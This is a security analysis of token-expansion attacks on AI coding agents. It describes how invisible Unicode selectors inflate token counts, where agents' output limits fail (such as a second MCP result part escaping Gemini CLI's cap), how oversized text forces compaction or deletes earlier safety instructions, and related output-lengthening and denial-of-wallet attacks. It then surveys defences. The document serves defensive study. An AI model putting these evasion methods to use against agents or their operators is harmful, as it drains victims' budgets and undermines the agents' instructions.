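Claude Code sets a limit, in tokens, on the output of tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving agents access to outside services. *Claude Code token & thinking limits*, also unofficial, gives the limit as 25,000, with a warning at 10,000. Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code* quotes an error in which the program refused a list of Twitter posts because it had 25,013 tokens. Claude Code may not have run a tokenizer to get this number,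 since dividing the text's length by four could also give such a precise figure. Xpoz, whose service returns such lists, advises customers to raise the limit, which would also let an attacker's text fill more of the window.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, originally kept at most 10 kilobytes or 256 lines of a command's output, as the source code in *include fractional portion of chunk that exceeds stdout/stderr limit* shows. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes the developer Mario Zechner's complaint that the model saw only the first and last 128 lines. It also gives a second-hand explanation for the limit, that the model's tokenizer was not public and asking OpenAI's servers for a token count took too long. The claim about the tokenizer is doubtful, because GPT-5's tokenizer is public. But the crude limit was a good defence against token expansion, since 10 kilobytes can never become more than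 10,240 tokens.

Codex now has a setting for the number of tokens it keeps from each tool result, and OpenAI's sample configuration sets it to 12,000. *Override truncation policy at model info level* shows that Codex stores this limit in tokens for some models and converts it to an approximate number of bytes for others. Traut, in *Improve token usage estimate for images*, gives Codex's ratio as four bytes per token. At that ratio, a limit of 12,000 tokens allows 48,000 bytes, which can become up to 48,000 tokens. The smaller coding agent sofos uses the same ratio to enforce its token budget.

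Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, limits each tool result to 40,000 characters by default, according to its settings page. This limit originally covered only shell commands. *feat(core): truncate large MCP tool output* (SandyTao520, 2026) extended it to MCP tools in March. According to an automatic review, the first version ignored the format in which MCP tools normally return text, so their results could still overflow the context window. The final version truncates results in that format if they consist of a single text part, but leaves results with several parts, such as text and images, at full length. An attacker who controls an MCP tool could therefore avoid the limit by adding a second part.

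The same change may have created a larger gap. SandyTao520 wanted to avoid cutting an emoji in half, so the program now selects the beginning and end of a long result by visible characters. An emoji with 250,000 selectors is far over the limit in bytes, UTF-16 units or code points, but it counts as one visible character, so the program has nothing to cut. This follows from the description of the change, which mentions tests with ordinary emoji but none with long chains of selectors.

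Zed's developers added a limit against "clearly large output" to the code editor's built-in *agent*. They set the limit at three bytes for each token in the model's context window. A 200,000-token window therefore allows 600,000 bytes, which is about 150,000 tokens of English. But text that the tokenizer cannot compress could produce 600,000 tokens, three times what the window holds.

| Limit | Tokens of English | Maximum tokens |
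|---|---|---|
| Codex, early version: 10,240 bytes | 2,560 | 10,240 |
| Codex, sample setting: 48,000 bytes | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| Claude Code, shell: 30,000 characters, if these are UTF-16 units | 7,500 | 90,000 |
| Claude Code, shell: 30,000 characters, if these are code points | 7,500 | 120,000 |
| Zed, for a 200,000-token window: 600,000 bytes | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| Gemini CLI: 40,000 characters, if it keeps whole visible characters | 10,000 | no limit |

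ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management* describes a library that lets the developer set a limit in either characters or tokens. Gemini CLI also has token limits, including 10,000 for a long tool result and 12,000 for a single turn of the conversation, but they are off by default.

### When a limit removes the wrong text

Even a working limit on the length of tool results can help an attacker, because the program has to discard some of the text. If a tool returns 20 emails as one long text, a single oversized email can use up most of the space. A program that keeps only the beginning and end of the result may then remove messages from other senders. The attacker only needs to exceed the limit for one tool result, not fill the context window.

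An agent could recover the missing messages by asking for the rest, and many tools can deliver a long result in pages. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) summarises a study by Petrova and colleagues of sessions with five coding tools: Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Aider. The agents never asked for the next page when a tool result was over the limit. The paper attributes this partly to programs that cut the text without telling the model. The study concerns ordinary long results, but an agent has no more reason to ask for the next page when an attacker has caused the cut.

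When a tool result is too large, Deep Agents, a toolkit from the software company LangChain, sends the model a message (*TOO_LARGE_TOOL_MSG*) saying that the full result is in a file. The message includes the beginning and end of the result and a suggestion to read the file in parts, for example 100 lines at a time. This should help with ordinary long results, but it is less suitable for a token-expansion attack, because an emoji with 250,000 selectors fits on one line.

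### Requests that no longer fit

If the oversized text gets past the limit, the history may become longer than the model's maximum input, and a provider would normally return an error. Exceeding a million-token window takes about a megabyte of four-byte selectors in an empty session, and less in a long one. Ordinary work can also fill a window. OpenAI warns in its description of Codex that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, potentially exhausting the context window.

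#### "Context overflow" in 2023

Input and output share the context window, so text that nearly fills it can also cut an answer short. Contestants exploited this in HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts to make language models disobey their instructions. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the technique as new and calls it "Context Overflow".

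In most of the contest's ten challenges, the model had to answer with exactly the words "I have been PWNED". ChatGPT often wrote the phrase and then continued, which made the answer invalid. One team added thousands of tokens to its prompt until the window had room for only about five more, so the model wrote the phrase and had to stop.

The second-placed team refined the trick. It used slashes to lengthen its prompt to 4,041 tokens, close to ChatGPT's limit of 4,097, and got the model to put an emoji after the phrase instead of a full stop. The emoji took three tokens, but only two remained, so it never appeared in the answer. The third-placed team wrote a program that automatically filled its prompts to six tokens below the limit.

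According to the second-placed team, the trick depended on a mistake by the organisers, who set a maximum answer length of 1,024 tokens for the other models but forgot to do so for ChatGPT. If the service had reserved 1,024 tokens for the answer, a prompt could have had at most 3,073 tokens. OpenAI's current limits leave 128,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra's answer, so a user could not reduce it to five tokens in the same way.

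The contestants used visible text and attacked only their own sessions, but the result shows that input length alone can change what a model outputs. If a company runs its own model without reserving space for the answer, a stranger's oversized email could cut off the agent's reply in the middle of a sentence or a tool command. This is an inference, because the contest did not involve agents.

### Sessions that cannot recover

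The worst outcome for an agent is a request that fails every time. The program adds an oversized email to the conversation history and sends the history to the provider, which rejects the request. If the program retries without removing the email, it gets the same error. Saving and reopening the session does not help, because the saved history still contains the email.

A program could ask the model to summarise the history and continue with the summary, but it would first have to remove the email or divide the history into pieces that fit, because the full history is too long for the model to read. Starting a new session may not be enough if the agent begins each session by reading its inbox, because the same email will still be there.

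This chain of events follows from how the loop works, and a well-written program can interrupt it at several points. Gemini CLI, for example, limits each request to ten attempts, which ends the repeated errors but does not shorten the request.

The reported failures in Codex resemble this situation, though ordinary output caused them. Rao's *fix* links to three complaints from users with very large projects, who reported that Codex became sluggish and then crashed, leaving a grey screen. Rao reproduced the problem by opening a large project and listing all its files, and traced it to a way of running commands that didn't limit the output it passed on. The description also mentions potentially high use of the context window, but a program can crash from handling too much text before the model's limit matters. An earlier *fix* dealt with commands whose output was too large for the window.

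No attacker caused these failures, but they show that one route through a program can lack a limit that other routes have, as with MCP tools in Gemini CLI. An attacker who found such a route could fill the context window with ordinary text, although unusual characters would reduce the number of bytes needed by up to a factor of four.

### Dropped messages

Some programs make room by deleting part of the conversation. The ractogateway library removes messages from the middle when the history nears the model's limit. It keeps the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and a set number of messages from the beginning and the end.

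Suppose a user tells an agent in the tenth message never to send documents outside the company. An oversized web page later fills the window, and the program deletes messages 5 to 30. The agent continues without the rule, even though the page contained no instruction to break it. This library keeps the operator's instructions, but a program that deleted the oldest messages first could remove them too. The library's source code shows that such deletions happen, but it is an inference that an attacker could use them to remove a safety instruction. The attacker would need some luck or knowledge of the session to remove the right one.

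A token estimate that is too low can keep the deletion from starting in time. With its default estimate, ractogateway would count the 25,000 selectors in the example email as 6,250 tokens. If they take 100,000, the program may calculate that everything fits and send a request that the provider rejects.

### Early compaction

Most coding agents make room with compaction, in which the model replaces a long history with a summary and the session continues from there. Gemini CLI does this by default when the conversation fills half the context window. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a similar threshold for Codex, and the sample configuration sets it at 64,000 tokens for a window of 128,000.

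If an agent compacts its context when a million-token window is half full, five emails of 100,000 tokens each will trigger compaction in a new session. In a session that already has 400,000 tokens, one is enough. The agent then loses detail from its real work to make room for invisible characters. Under Gemini CLI's optional token limits, compaction starts at 150,000 tokens, and the program always retains 40,000.

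An attacker could cause this repeatedly. If every page of a website contains 100,000 tokens of selectors, an agent that compacts its history at 150,000 tokens would have to do so after almost every page. Later summaries would partly summarise earlier ones, so any detail that one omitted would be lost. The harm to the agent's work depends on how well the model summarises and whether the important facts are also in files it can reread.

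Compaction can also start too late, for the same reason as deletion. Suppose an agent with the sample configuration has a history of 40,000 tokens and reads c code points that take four tokens each. The true total is 40,000 + 4c tokens, but a program that divides the number of code points by four would estimate 40,000 + c/4.

| Code points in the new text | True total | Estimated total | Consequence |
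|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 64,000 | 41,500 | compaction should start |
| 22,000 | 128,000 | 45,500 | the window is full |
| 96,000 | 424,000 | 64,000 | the program starts compaction |

Any text between 22,000 and 96,000 such characters would overflow the window without triggering compaction. If the program divides bytes by four, as Codex does, the range is much narrower, because the window is full at 88,000 bytes of incompressible text and compaction starts at 96,000. With ordinary English, the estimate is about right, so compaction starts well before the window is full.

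Providers usually report the actual number of input tokens with each response, so an agent can correct its estimate after every successful request. The count comes too late for text the agent has just added, and a rejected request may not return one.

### Worse answers

An attack can do damage even if all the text fits in the context window. The developer Garrit (*Don't trust large context windows*, 2026) argues that models begin to forget earlier instructions after about 100,000 tokens, however large the advertised window is. If so, the single email in the example would be enough to push an agent past the point where its work suffers. Garrit cites two studies for the claim that performance declines gradually as the window fills, but the 100,000-token threshold comes from a video and matches Garrit's own experience with coding agents, so it is a rough guide at best.

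Garrit also points out that compaction starts only after the history has become long, so the model that writes the summary is already working under poor conditions. Garrit prefers to start a new session with a hand-written description of the task. An attacker who forces compaction early in a session might reduce this problem, since the model would be summarising a shorter history, but most of that history would be the attacker's text.

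The kind of filler probably matters as well as its length. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, varied selectors did far more harm than a single repeated one, so a block of identical selectors at the end of an email may harm a model's performance less than an equally long block of random ones. However, those tests used short maths problems, so they do not show how much worse an agent becomes at a long task when 100,000 tokens of its history are selectors.

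## What the extra tokens cost, compared with other ways of wasting them

Expanded text costs money every time an agent sends its history to the model. An attacker can also run up the bill in other ways, most of which make the model generate more output instead of giving it more input.

### The repeated bill

Suppose a text adds E extra tokens to an agent's history, and the agent then sends that history to the model in n requests. The victim pays for

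E × n

extra input tokens. If 50,000 extra tokens stay in the history for 20 requests, the victim pays for one million.

Caching lowers the price of every request after the first. If a cached token costs a share c of the normal price, the bill is equivalent to

E × (1 + c × (n − 1))

tokens at full price. When the repeats cost a tenth, this comes to 50,000 × (1 + 0.1 × 19) = 145,000 tokens. Current discounts are larger. Cached input costs a fortieth of the normal price on Claude Fable 5.2 and a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI charges more than the normal price to write text to the cache. The table leaves out any such charge for Fable.

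| Model and pricing | First request | 19 repeats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, no caching | $0.40 | $7.60 | $8.00 |
| Fable 5.2, if repeats cost a tenth | $0.40 | $0.76 | $1.16 |
| Fable 5.2, current cache price | $0.40 | $0.19 | $0.59 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, current cache prices | $0.50 | $0.38 | $0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no caching | $0.10 | $1.90 | $2.00 |

The attacker needs about 50 kilobytes of text for this, or 12,500 variation selectors at four tokens each. A session's cost can fall between the cached and uncached prices because providers cache text only for a limited time. If the agent waits too long for a slow tool or an absent user, the next request costs the full price again. Prices also change quickly. TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* listed Fable 5's input price as $10 per million tokens in August 2026, 25% more than Fable 5.2 costs now.

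A larger text does not always lead to a larger bill, because it also brings compaction closer. Suppose an agent compacts its history at 500,000 tokens, each ordinary step adds 2,000, and the attacker's text arrives at the start. The text then stays in the history for (500,000 − E) / 2,000 requests. Multiplying this by E gives the total number of extra tokens, which is highest when the text takes up half of the available space:

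| Extra tokens in the text | Requests before compaction | Extra tokens in total | Fable 5.2, no caching | Fable 5.2, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 225 | 11.25 million | $90 | $2.64 |
| 250,000 | 125 | 31.25 million | $250 | $8.20 |
| 450,000 | 25 | 11.25 million | $90 | $5.76 |

These costs are for unusually long sessions. If the task ends after 20 steps, even the text with 250,000 extra tokens costs $40 without caching and about $3 with it.

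### Who pays

Whoever buys the tokens pays for the extra ones. A company that builds an application on a provider's model pays for every token its customers' documents produce, so a contract with five times the usual number of tokens raises the company's costs without the customer noticing. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a personal pay-per-token account pays directly. If the service is free or has a fixed monthly price, the provider bears the computing cost, but the user may reach a usage limit sooner. A company that runs an open model on its own servers isn't billed for tokens but loses computing time.

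Attackers who send the text from their own pay-per-token accounts pay for it themselves. To make someone else pay, they need a free service, a company's public chatbot or an agent that reads text from strangers. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar division for attacks on a model's output. The provider pays when a malicious user or a competitor overloads its service. Legitimate users pay when their request includes a document or code repository that an attacker has tampered with, or passes through a dishonest intermediary.

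### Attacks that make the model write more

Output is a tempting target because it costs five times as much as input on the models in the first section's price table. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ThinkTrap* that a model processes the whole input in one pass but needs another pass for every token it writes.

#### Self-doubt

Miao and colleagues put an optimised string of text before a question so that the model starts its answer with doubt and keeps reconsidering. This made answers to school-level maths problems up to 31.5 times as long when the attacker had full access to the model's internal values, and up to 18.5 times as long when the attacker could only send queries.

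Earlier attacks tried to make a model repeat a long passage or never end its answer. These attacks are hard to optimise because a single unexpected token can change the rest of the answer. Miao and colleagues therefore aim only for a short opening phrase, such as "Okay, so I need to add a twist". They chose it partly by its perplexity, which is higher for text the model is less likely to produce. The phrase scored 82 on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, while "Okay, so I should think again and again" scored 229 and would have been harder to induce.

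#### Endless reasoning

Li and colleagues search for prompts that produce extremely long answers. They repeatedly change a prompt and measure only the length of each answer. The attacker needs ordinary access to the service and enough money for the search. There are too many possible prompts to search directly. In a typical large model, a 100-token prompt corresponds to more than 400,000 numbers, so the method varies a much smaller set of numbers and converts the result back into text.

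In a test on a private server with 16 processors, five attack requests per minute made responses up to 100 times slower and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases, the service failed completely. Li and colleagues give ten requests per minute as a typical limit for commercial services, so such a limit would not have stopped the attack. They also found prompts that made commercial GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models produce excessively long answers, but they measured the effect on other users only on their own server.

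#### Chains of tool calls

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built a malicious MCP server that makes an agent call the same tool repeatedly and write out a long list each time before it receives the real result. The attacker must control a tool that the agent uses. On one set of tasks, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 output tokens per query, 658 times the 87 it wrote with a benign server. That was the highest ratio of any combination they tested, and the lowest was more than 65.

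The agent usually completed the task anyway. On another set of tasks with Llama 3.3 70B, the attack produced both long chains and a correct result for 96.2% of queries, while the honest server had a success rate of 98.1%. Prompt filters and programs that monitor an agent's steps seldom detected the attack.

A provider's maximum answer length limits most attacks that lengthen output, but Zhou and colleagues avoid it by spreading the output over several calls. Their attack produced an average of 57,255 tokens, more than three times the 16,384 that their set-up allowed in a single answer.

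The 658-fold increase in output costs only about $2 because the normal output was so short. At Fable 5.2's price, 87 output tokens cost about a third of a cent and 57,255 cost $2.29. The example with 50,000 extra input tokens costs between $0.59 and $8 on the same model. The whole bill would probably rise by less than 658 times, because that factor covers only output and an agent's input costs money with or without an attack.

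### Weaker per byte, but easier to use

The table sets token expansion beside the three attacks on output.

| Attack | Main result | What the attacker needs | What limits the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token expansion | about 4 times as many input tokens as English of the same size | a text that the victim's model reads | one token per byte, for each request that includes the text |
| *Chatter Attack* | output up to 31.5 times as long | full access to the model, or queries for a weaker version | the maximum answer length |
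| *ThinkTrap* | throughput down to 1% | queries and a budget for the search | the maximum answer length |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | output up to 658 times as long | control of a tool | the maximum answer length times the number of calls |

Token expansion is by far the weakest of these attacks relative to the amount of text the attacker has to send. A prompt of 100 ordinary tokens takes about 400 bytes. If it leads to an answer of 128,000 tokens, the output limit OpenAI sets for GPT-6 Astra, the answer costs $5.12 at Fable 5.2's price. The same money buys 640,000 input tokens, which require at least 640 kilobytes of text in a single request, or 1,600 times as much. Repeated requests narrow the gap but do not close it, and the long answer can also remain in an agent's history and add to the cost of later requests.

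Token expansion also adds little to what an attacker can do with ordinary text. An attacker who can send a megabyte of selectors can often send four megabytes of English instead, so the selectors mainly help hide the text's length.

Token-expansion attacks have the advantage of requiring almost no skill. The attacker doesn't need to query the model or optimise a prompt, and can test the text beforehand on a public tokenizer. The result is also more certain than that of an attack on output, which works only if the model responds as intended and may fail on a new version. The tokenizer turns expanded text into tokens before the model starts to respond, so a limit on the length of the answer doesn't reduce their number.

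The victim may also have no reason to look for a problem. In tests by paultendo, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed flooded contracts correctly, so only the bill was unusual. Some attacks on output share this advantage. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier method, Overthink, which hides decoy puzzles in a document that the model retrieves. The model spends tokens on the puzzles but still answers the user's question correctly. Overthink is the closest alternative to token expansion, because both can work through a document alone. It can waste output tokens, which are more expensive, but only if the model tries to solve the puzzles.

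An attacker could use both methods in one document, with expanded text to raise the cost of every request and a puzzle to raise the cost of the answer.

### How official bodies classify the risk

#### OWASP

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of ten major risks for language-model applications, drawing on thousands of real security incidents. SC Media reports that "unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place in the 2025 list to sixth. The term covers applications that do not properly control how they use resources. It includes attacks on budgets and availability, as well as copying a model by sending it huge numbers of questions. The rise reflects concern about a broad group of problems, including the growing complexity of agents, so it is not evidence that token expansion has become more common.

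Zilberman pointed out in 2025 that token expansion fits the category well. SC Media's earlier summary of the 2025 entry listed excessive use of pay-per-query services, which can leave providers with unsustainable costs.

The new edition also describes how repeated input raises costs. In OWASP's example, a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, a 500-fold increase. If every turn added the same amount of text, the increase would be 100-fold, so later turns must add more text or use more expensive tokens. If the cost rose evenly from turn to turn, the session would cost about $25. OWASP's total of hundreds of dollars comes from many such sessions, or longer ones, and no single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit.

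Token expansion can move a session to the higher price immediately. On Fable 5.2, an attacker can fit 62,500 extra tokens into a single message of about 63 kilobytes, and those tokens add $0.50 to every uncached request.

#### MITRE

MITRE D3FEND's *Agentic Resource Consumption* reproduces the entry closest to token expansion in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry covers attackers who push an agent into making wasteful tool calls or endlessly delegating tasks to itself. One of its examples is an instruction to summarise a text 1,000 times. Token expansion fits this entry poorly because it needs no instruction and may leave the agent's tool calls unchanged.

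#### Five national cyber agencies

In October 2026 the cyber security agencies of Canada, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. ExecutiveGov reports that it distinguishes two kinds of attack:

- Denial-of-tokens attacks use up an organisation's supply of tokens or push it over its rate limits, so that legitimate users lose access. Attackers often do this with automated prompts or by misusing public AI tools.
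- Denial-of-wallet attacks aim at the budget. Attackers use complex queries, or loops in which a model repeatedly processes its own output.

Token expansion can serve either purpose. The million tokens in the earlier example cost up to $8 on Fable 5.2, which is a small denial of wallet. But a customer on OpenAI's Build tier can use at most one million tokens per minute. If 20 agents of the same company each read a text with 50,000 extra tokens within a minute, those tokens alone use up the company's allowance, and its other requests have to wait. This delay may matter more than the money if the company has a low rate limit.

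The agencies recommend dividing an organisation's uses of AI into three tiers. The top tier is cyber defence and incident response, the second is core business functions such as compliance, and the third is routine work such as drafting emails, which the organisation can slow down when demand is high. Reserving capacity for the top tier costs extra, but it would limit the damage if expanded text reached an email assistant, as long as the assistant could not draw on the reserved tokens. It would help less if the text reached an agent in the top tier, such as one that reads suspicious files for a security team.

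gHale (2026), in *How to Manage SI Tokens*, where SI stands for "super intelligence", explains why the agencies consider these costs hard to predict. Consumption depends on the length of prompts and answers, the context that the model receives and the features in use. ExecutiveGov adds that agents process earlier content again at each step, which is the reason for the n in the formula. Neither account mentions Unicode or tokenizers, although both would help to explain why the length of a prompt is a poor guide to its cost.

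The monitoring company Coralogix describes token expansion more directly, including rare character sequences and encodings that break into many tokens in its list of denial-of-service patterns. It calls such inputs expensive to tokenize, which is misleading because most of the computation goes into running the model on the resulting tokens.

### Simulations and real cases

The security company Forcepoint simulated agent-tool fan-out, one of the scenarios in OWASP's new list. SC Media reports that a research agent looked up a topic in a source that kept returning more "related topics". Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. An agent with a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics and an automatic stop made one call, which cost $0.02.

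The ratio of 500 to one is weak evidence about real attacks, because Forcepoint chose both the maximum of 500 calls and the fixed price of two cents per call. The agent also used a simulated lookup instead of a live website. Jyotika Singh, the researcher who described the test, said that a real agent with no limit on calls could spend far more than $10.

The fixed price also leaves out the growth of the history. Fable 5.2 charges two cents to read 2,500 tokens once. If every call adds 2,500 tokens to the history and the agent resends all of it each time without caching, 100 calls cost about $101 instead of the fixed-price $2. A malicious source could make each result even larger by filling it with selectors. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not seen a real case of agent-tool fan-out.

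The security company Bitsight calls attacks that make an AI system waste tokens "token torching". In *Token Torching*, Stevens classifies them as a type of denial of wallet and gives three methods: hiding contradictions in a text, hiding puzzles in it, and writing prompts that require long answers or many tool calls. All three depend on the meaning of the text, so token expansion would be a separate method.

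Bitsight had not seen a confirmed case when IT Brew reported on the July 2026 post in *Meet the newest AI security threat*. Stevens had found 275 results on the deep and dark web in which people claimed to have carried out such an attack or discussed how to do it, but no proof. She suggested that attackers might want to limit a company's resources, cause a nuisance or distract its security team from another attack.

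Attackers already profit from other kinds of denial of wallet. Thoughtworks' *The token bleed* describes malicious add-ons for JetBrains programming tools. The add-ons steal developers' AI access keys, which criminals use to resell the victims' paid access. It cites an estimate that one such campaign can cost a compromised account about $100,000 a day. To cause the same loss on Fable 5.2 with the 50,000-token example, an attacker would need agents to read 12,500 such emails a day without caching, or about 170,000 with it, and would earn nothing from them.

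The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried token expansion. A victim may see only a higher bill for requests that otherwise look normal. Singh points out that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance departments rarely examine prompts.

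## Defences and what they cost legitimate users

A program can stop most expanded text before it reaches the model, but nearly every check also affects some ordinary writing. The table lists the defences in the order they apply to an input.

| Defence | Stops | Misses | Legitimate users it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte limit | any single oversized input | many small inputs | writers of scripts with two or three bytes per letter |
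| Token limit | the same, more precisely | expanded text below the limit | speakers of languages with a high token premium |
| Cap per visible character | an emoji with thousands of selectors | a few selectors after every letter | almost nobody, if the cap is generous |
| Removing invisible characters | selectors and joiners | look-alikes and rare characters | users of some emoji, East Asian names, Persian and Indic scripts |
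| Rewriting look-alikes | altered contracts | letters missing from the list | writers of Russian, Turkish or Hausa |
| Tokens-per-byte check | dense expansion of any kind | light or diluted expansion | speakers of languages that tokenizers split into bytes |
| Agent limits | stuck sessions and repeated costs | small extra costs | people with long tasks |

### A byte limit, then a token count

A limit of 100,000 UTF-8 bytes guarantees at most 100,000 tokens, whatever characters the attacker chooses, unless the tokenizer lengthens the text by normalising it. The check is quick and requires no knowledge of the model.

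It treats languages unequally, however. The next table applies the tokens-per-byte ratios that Zhang and colleagues measured to a text of exactly 100,000 bytes.

| Text | Letters or selectors that fit | Tokens, Qwen3.8 | Tokens, MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 100,000 | 23,000 | 22,000 |
| Russian | about 50,000 | 15,000 | 17,000 |
| Thai | about 33,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Amharic | about 33,000 | 53,000 | 89,000 |
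| Four-byte selectors | 25,000 | up to 100,000 | up to 100,000 |

Under a byte limit, a Thai writer can enter only a third as many letters as an English writer, even though the Thai text uses less than half as many tokens on Qwen3.8. An operator with Thai customers can set a higher byte limit and use a token count for finer control.

The byte limit has to come before the count because some tokenizer libraries become very slow on long unbroken text. With tiktoken's older method, the earlier example of 100,000 letters in one piece took about 4.9 billion checks, while 10,000 letters would take about 49 million. Willison advises cutting a text by characters before counting for the same reason, but bytes are the safer unit because 100,000 code points can contain 400,000 bytes. An exact count for Claude also requires sending the whole text to Anthropic. As a further safeguard, GitHub's tokenizer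 can stop counting as soon as the total passes a set limit.

A program that normalises text needs two length checks, one before normalising and one after. *Late-Unicode normalisation as a DoS primitive* recommends normalising first and checking the result, which catches characters that grow. But without an earlier limit, an attacker could make the program normalise a text of any size. If the program accepts at most 100,000 bytes before applying NFKC, the result can't exceed 1.1 million bytes, even if the text consists entirely of the character ﷺ. The second check can then reject the result if it is too long.

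Tokens should be counted with the model's own tokenizer, but it is easy to use the wrong one. Willison, who maintains the token-counting tool ttok, discovered in 2026 that it still used GPT-4's tokenizer by default. OpenAI had not confirmed which tokenizer GPT-6 uses, so Willison relied on an experiment by William Liu. It had found the same token count, 44,794, for 31 test texts on seven models from the GPT-5.5, 5.6 and 6 generations.

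Developers cannot correct a count from the wrong tokenizer with a fixed factor, because the error depends on the text. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the count rose by 46% for the system prompt that Willison tested but by only 8% for a 30-page PDF. The error can be much larger in languages other than English. The premium for Hindi is 4.78 on cl100k_base but about 1.6 on o200k_base. A check that uses cl100k_base for a model built on o200k_base would therefore count about three times the true number of tokens in Hindi documents and might reject harmless ones.

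A token limit caps the number of tokens in one input but does not detect an attack. The flooded contract in paultendo's tests took 4,567 tokens, far fewer than a real 100-page contract, so a limit low enough to block it would also block real contracts and make the service useless. Even a generous limit restricts writers of some languages. A limit of 25,000 tokens allows about 100,000 characters of English. With o200k_base, N'Ko takes 8.92 times as many tokens as English for the same content, so a writer of N'Ko can fit only the equivalent of about 11,000 English characters.

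### A cap for each visible character

Gagnon's filter, which replaces any visible character that produces too many tokens, can remove an oversized emoji and keep the rest of the message.

The cap has to allow real emoji. The family emoji has seven code points and 25 bytes. One of the longest in ordinary use, two people with different skin tones kissing, has ten code points and 35 bytes. A cap of ten code points would allow both and reject Felix's telephone sign, which has 17. Some scripts stack several signs on one letter, so an operator with an international audience might choose a cap of 32.

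Counting code points is simpler than Gagnon's token count, because it needs no tokenizer and gives the same result for every model. A program that runs the tokenizer on each visible character must still apply the byte limit first, because an emoji with 250,000 selectors reaches the tokenizer as a single piece.

An attacker can stay within a cap on code points per visible character by spreading the selectors across many characters. A plain letter with nine four-byte selectors has ten code points and 37 bytes, so it can become 37 tokens. A document of 10,000 such letters could reach 370,000 tokens, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary English of the same visible length. With a cap of 32 code points, a document of that length could reach 1.25 million tokens. The cap helps remove a single bad emoji, but controlling the total requires a limit on the whole text.

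Gagnon's method also replaces every visible character that contains a disallowed invisible character, such as a joiner or selector. This rule is much stricter than the token cap. It would replace the family emoji, which needs joiners, and the usual red heart, which includes the selector U+FE0F.

Unicode's Stream-Safe rule splits up long runs of stacked accents but doesn't shorten the text, so it doesn't work as a cap. Servo's *Module unicode_normalization::stream_safe* documents a library that inserts an invisible code point, U+034F, when more than 30 accents follow one another, to help programs normalise text with limited memory. Each inserted code point takes two bytes, so a stack of 3,000 accents becomes slightly longer and still looks like one character.

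### Normalisation and invisible characters

Normalisation is a weak defence. In Felix's PostgreSQL test, all four standard forms kept every selector. NFKC does convert some look-alikes, mainly the styled letters that Unicode includes for mathematics and East Asian typesetting. For example, it replaces the four-byte mathematical bold 𝐇 with an ordinary H.

*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, reports that Unicode's list of look-alikes has 1,402 single characters that resemble a Latin letter or a digit, and that NFKC turns 797 of them into ordinary text. NFKC misses the other 605, or 43%, including the Cyrillic а. It can also change the meaning of a text by replacing superscripts with normal digits, so 10² becomes 102.

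#### Removing selectors

Felix suggests that critical applications remove variation selectors entirely unless they have a legitimate use. This stops both the oversized emoji and the selectors hidden between letters.

Removing variation selectors usually loses little. A colour telephone emoji may become a black symbol, and a mathematician loses the choice between a slanted and a vertical stroke in ≠. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences*, programs that don't support selectors should behave as if they were absent, and for most standardised combinations many readers would ideally not notice the difference. East Asian names are more sensitive, because a selector may record the exact form of a character that a family uses. That information is of little use to a language model but matters to a civil registry. An operator can avoid the problem by storing the original and removing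 selectors only from the copy sent to the model.

Mongolian has its own variation selectors, outside the 256 that attackers use. A filter should therefore list those 256 rather than delete every character that Unicode classifies as a variation selector.

A more selective program could delete only the variation selectors that count as misplaced under the proposal by Freytag and colleagues. This would leave one selector on an emoji that had 10,000. But if a contract had a selector after every letter, the program would keep them all, because each follows a suitable character. To remove those, it would have to check each combination of character and selector against Unicode's published lists, which contain no combinations for the ordinary letters a to z.

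| Rule | Selectors left after an emoji with 10,000 | Selectors left in "the" with one per letter | Legitimate text that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all 256 selectors | 0 | 0 | some emoji, East Asian characters and mathematical signs |
| Keep the first after a suitable character | 1 | 3 | almost none |
| Keep only the combinations that Unicode lists | 0 or 1 | 0 | combinations newer than the program's list |

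A rule that allowed only one selector per visible character would be too strict. Freytag and colleagues give a Burmese example in which a letter and its vowel sign form one visible character but each have a selector.

#### Removing joiners

Deleting joiners does more harm, because some languages use them to distinguish words. Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) to keep two letters from connecting. Davis and Suignard (2025), in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, cite a Persian word that means "names" without it and "a letter" with it. The Malayalam word for eyewitness is incorrect without the non-joiner. Deleting the zero-width joiner from "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala makes the first word look wrong.

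Other invisible characters have similar uses. Thai, Khmer and Burmese don't put visible spaces between words, and the Unicode Consortium says writers can mark word boundaries with the zero-width space (U+200B). Unlike most selectors, these characters can affect how a model interprets the text, so removing them can still do damage even if only the model's copy is changed.

Davis and Suignard give rules for where joiners may appear in identifiers such as user names. The non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect. Either the joiner or the non-joiner may follow a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel in many Indic scripts. A filter for general text would also need an exception for emoji.

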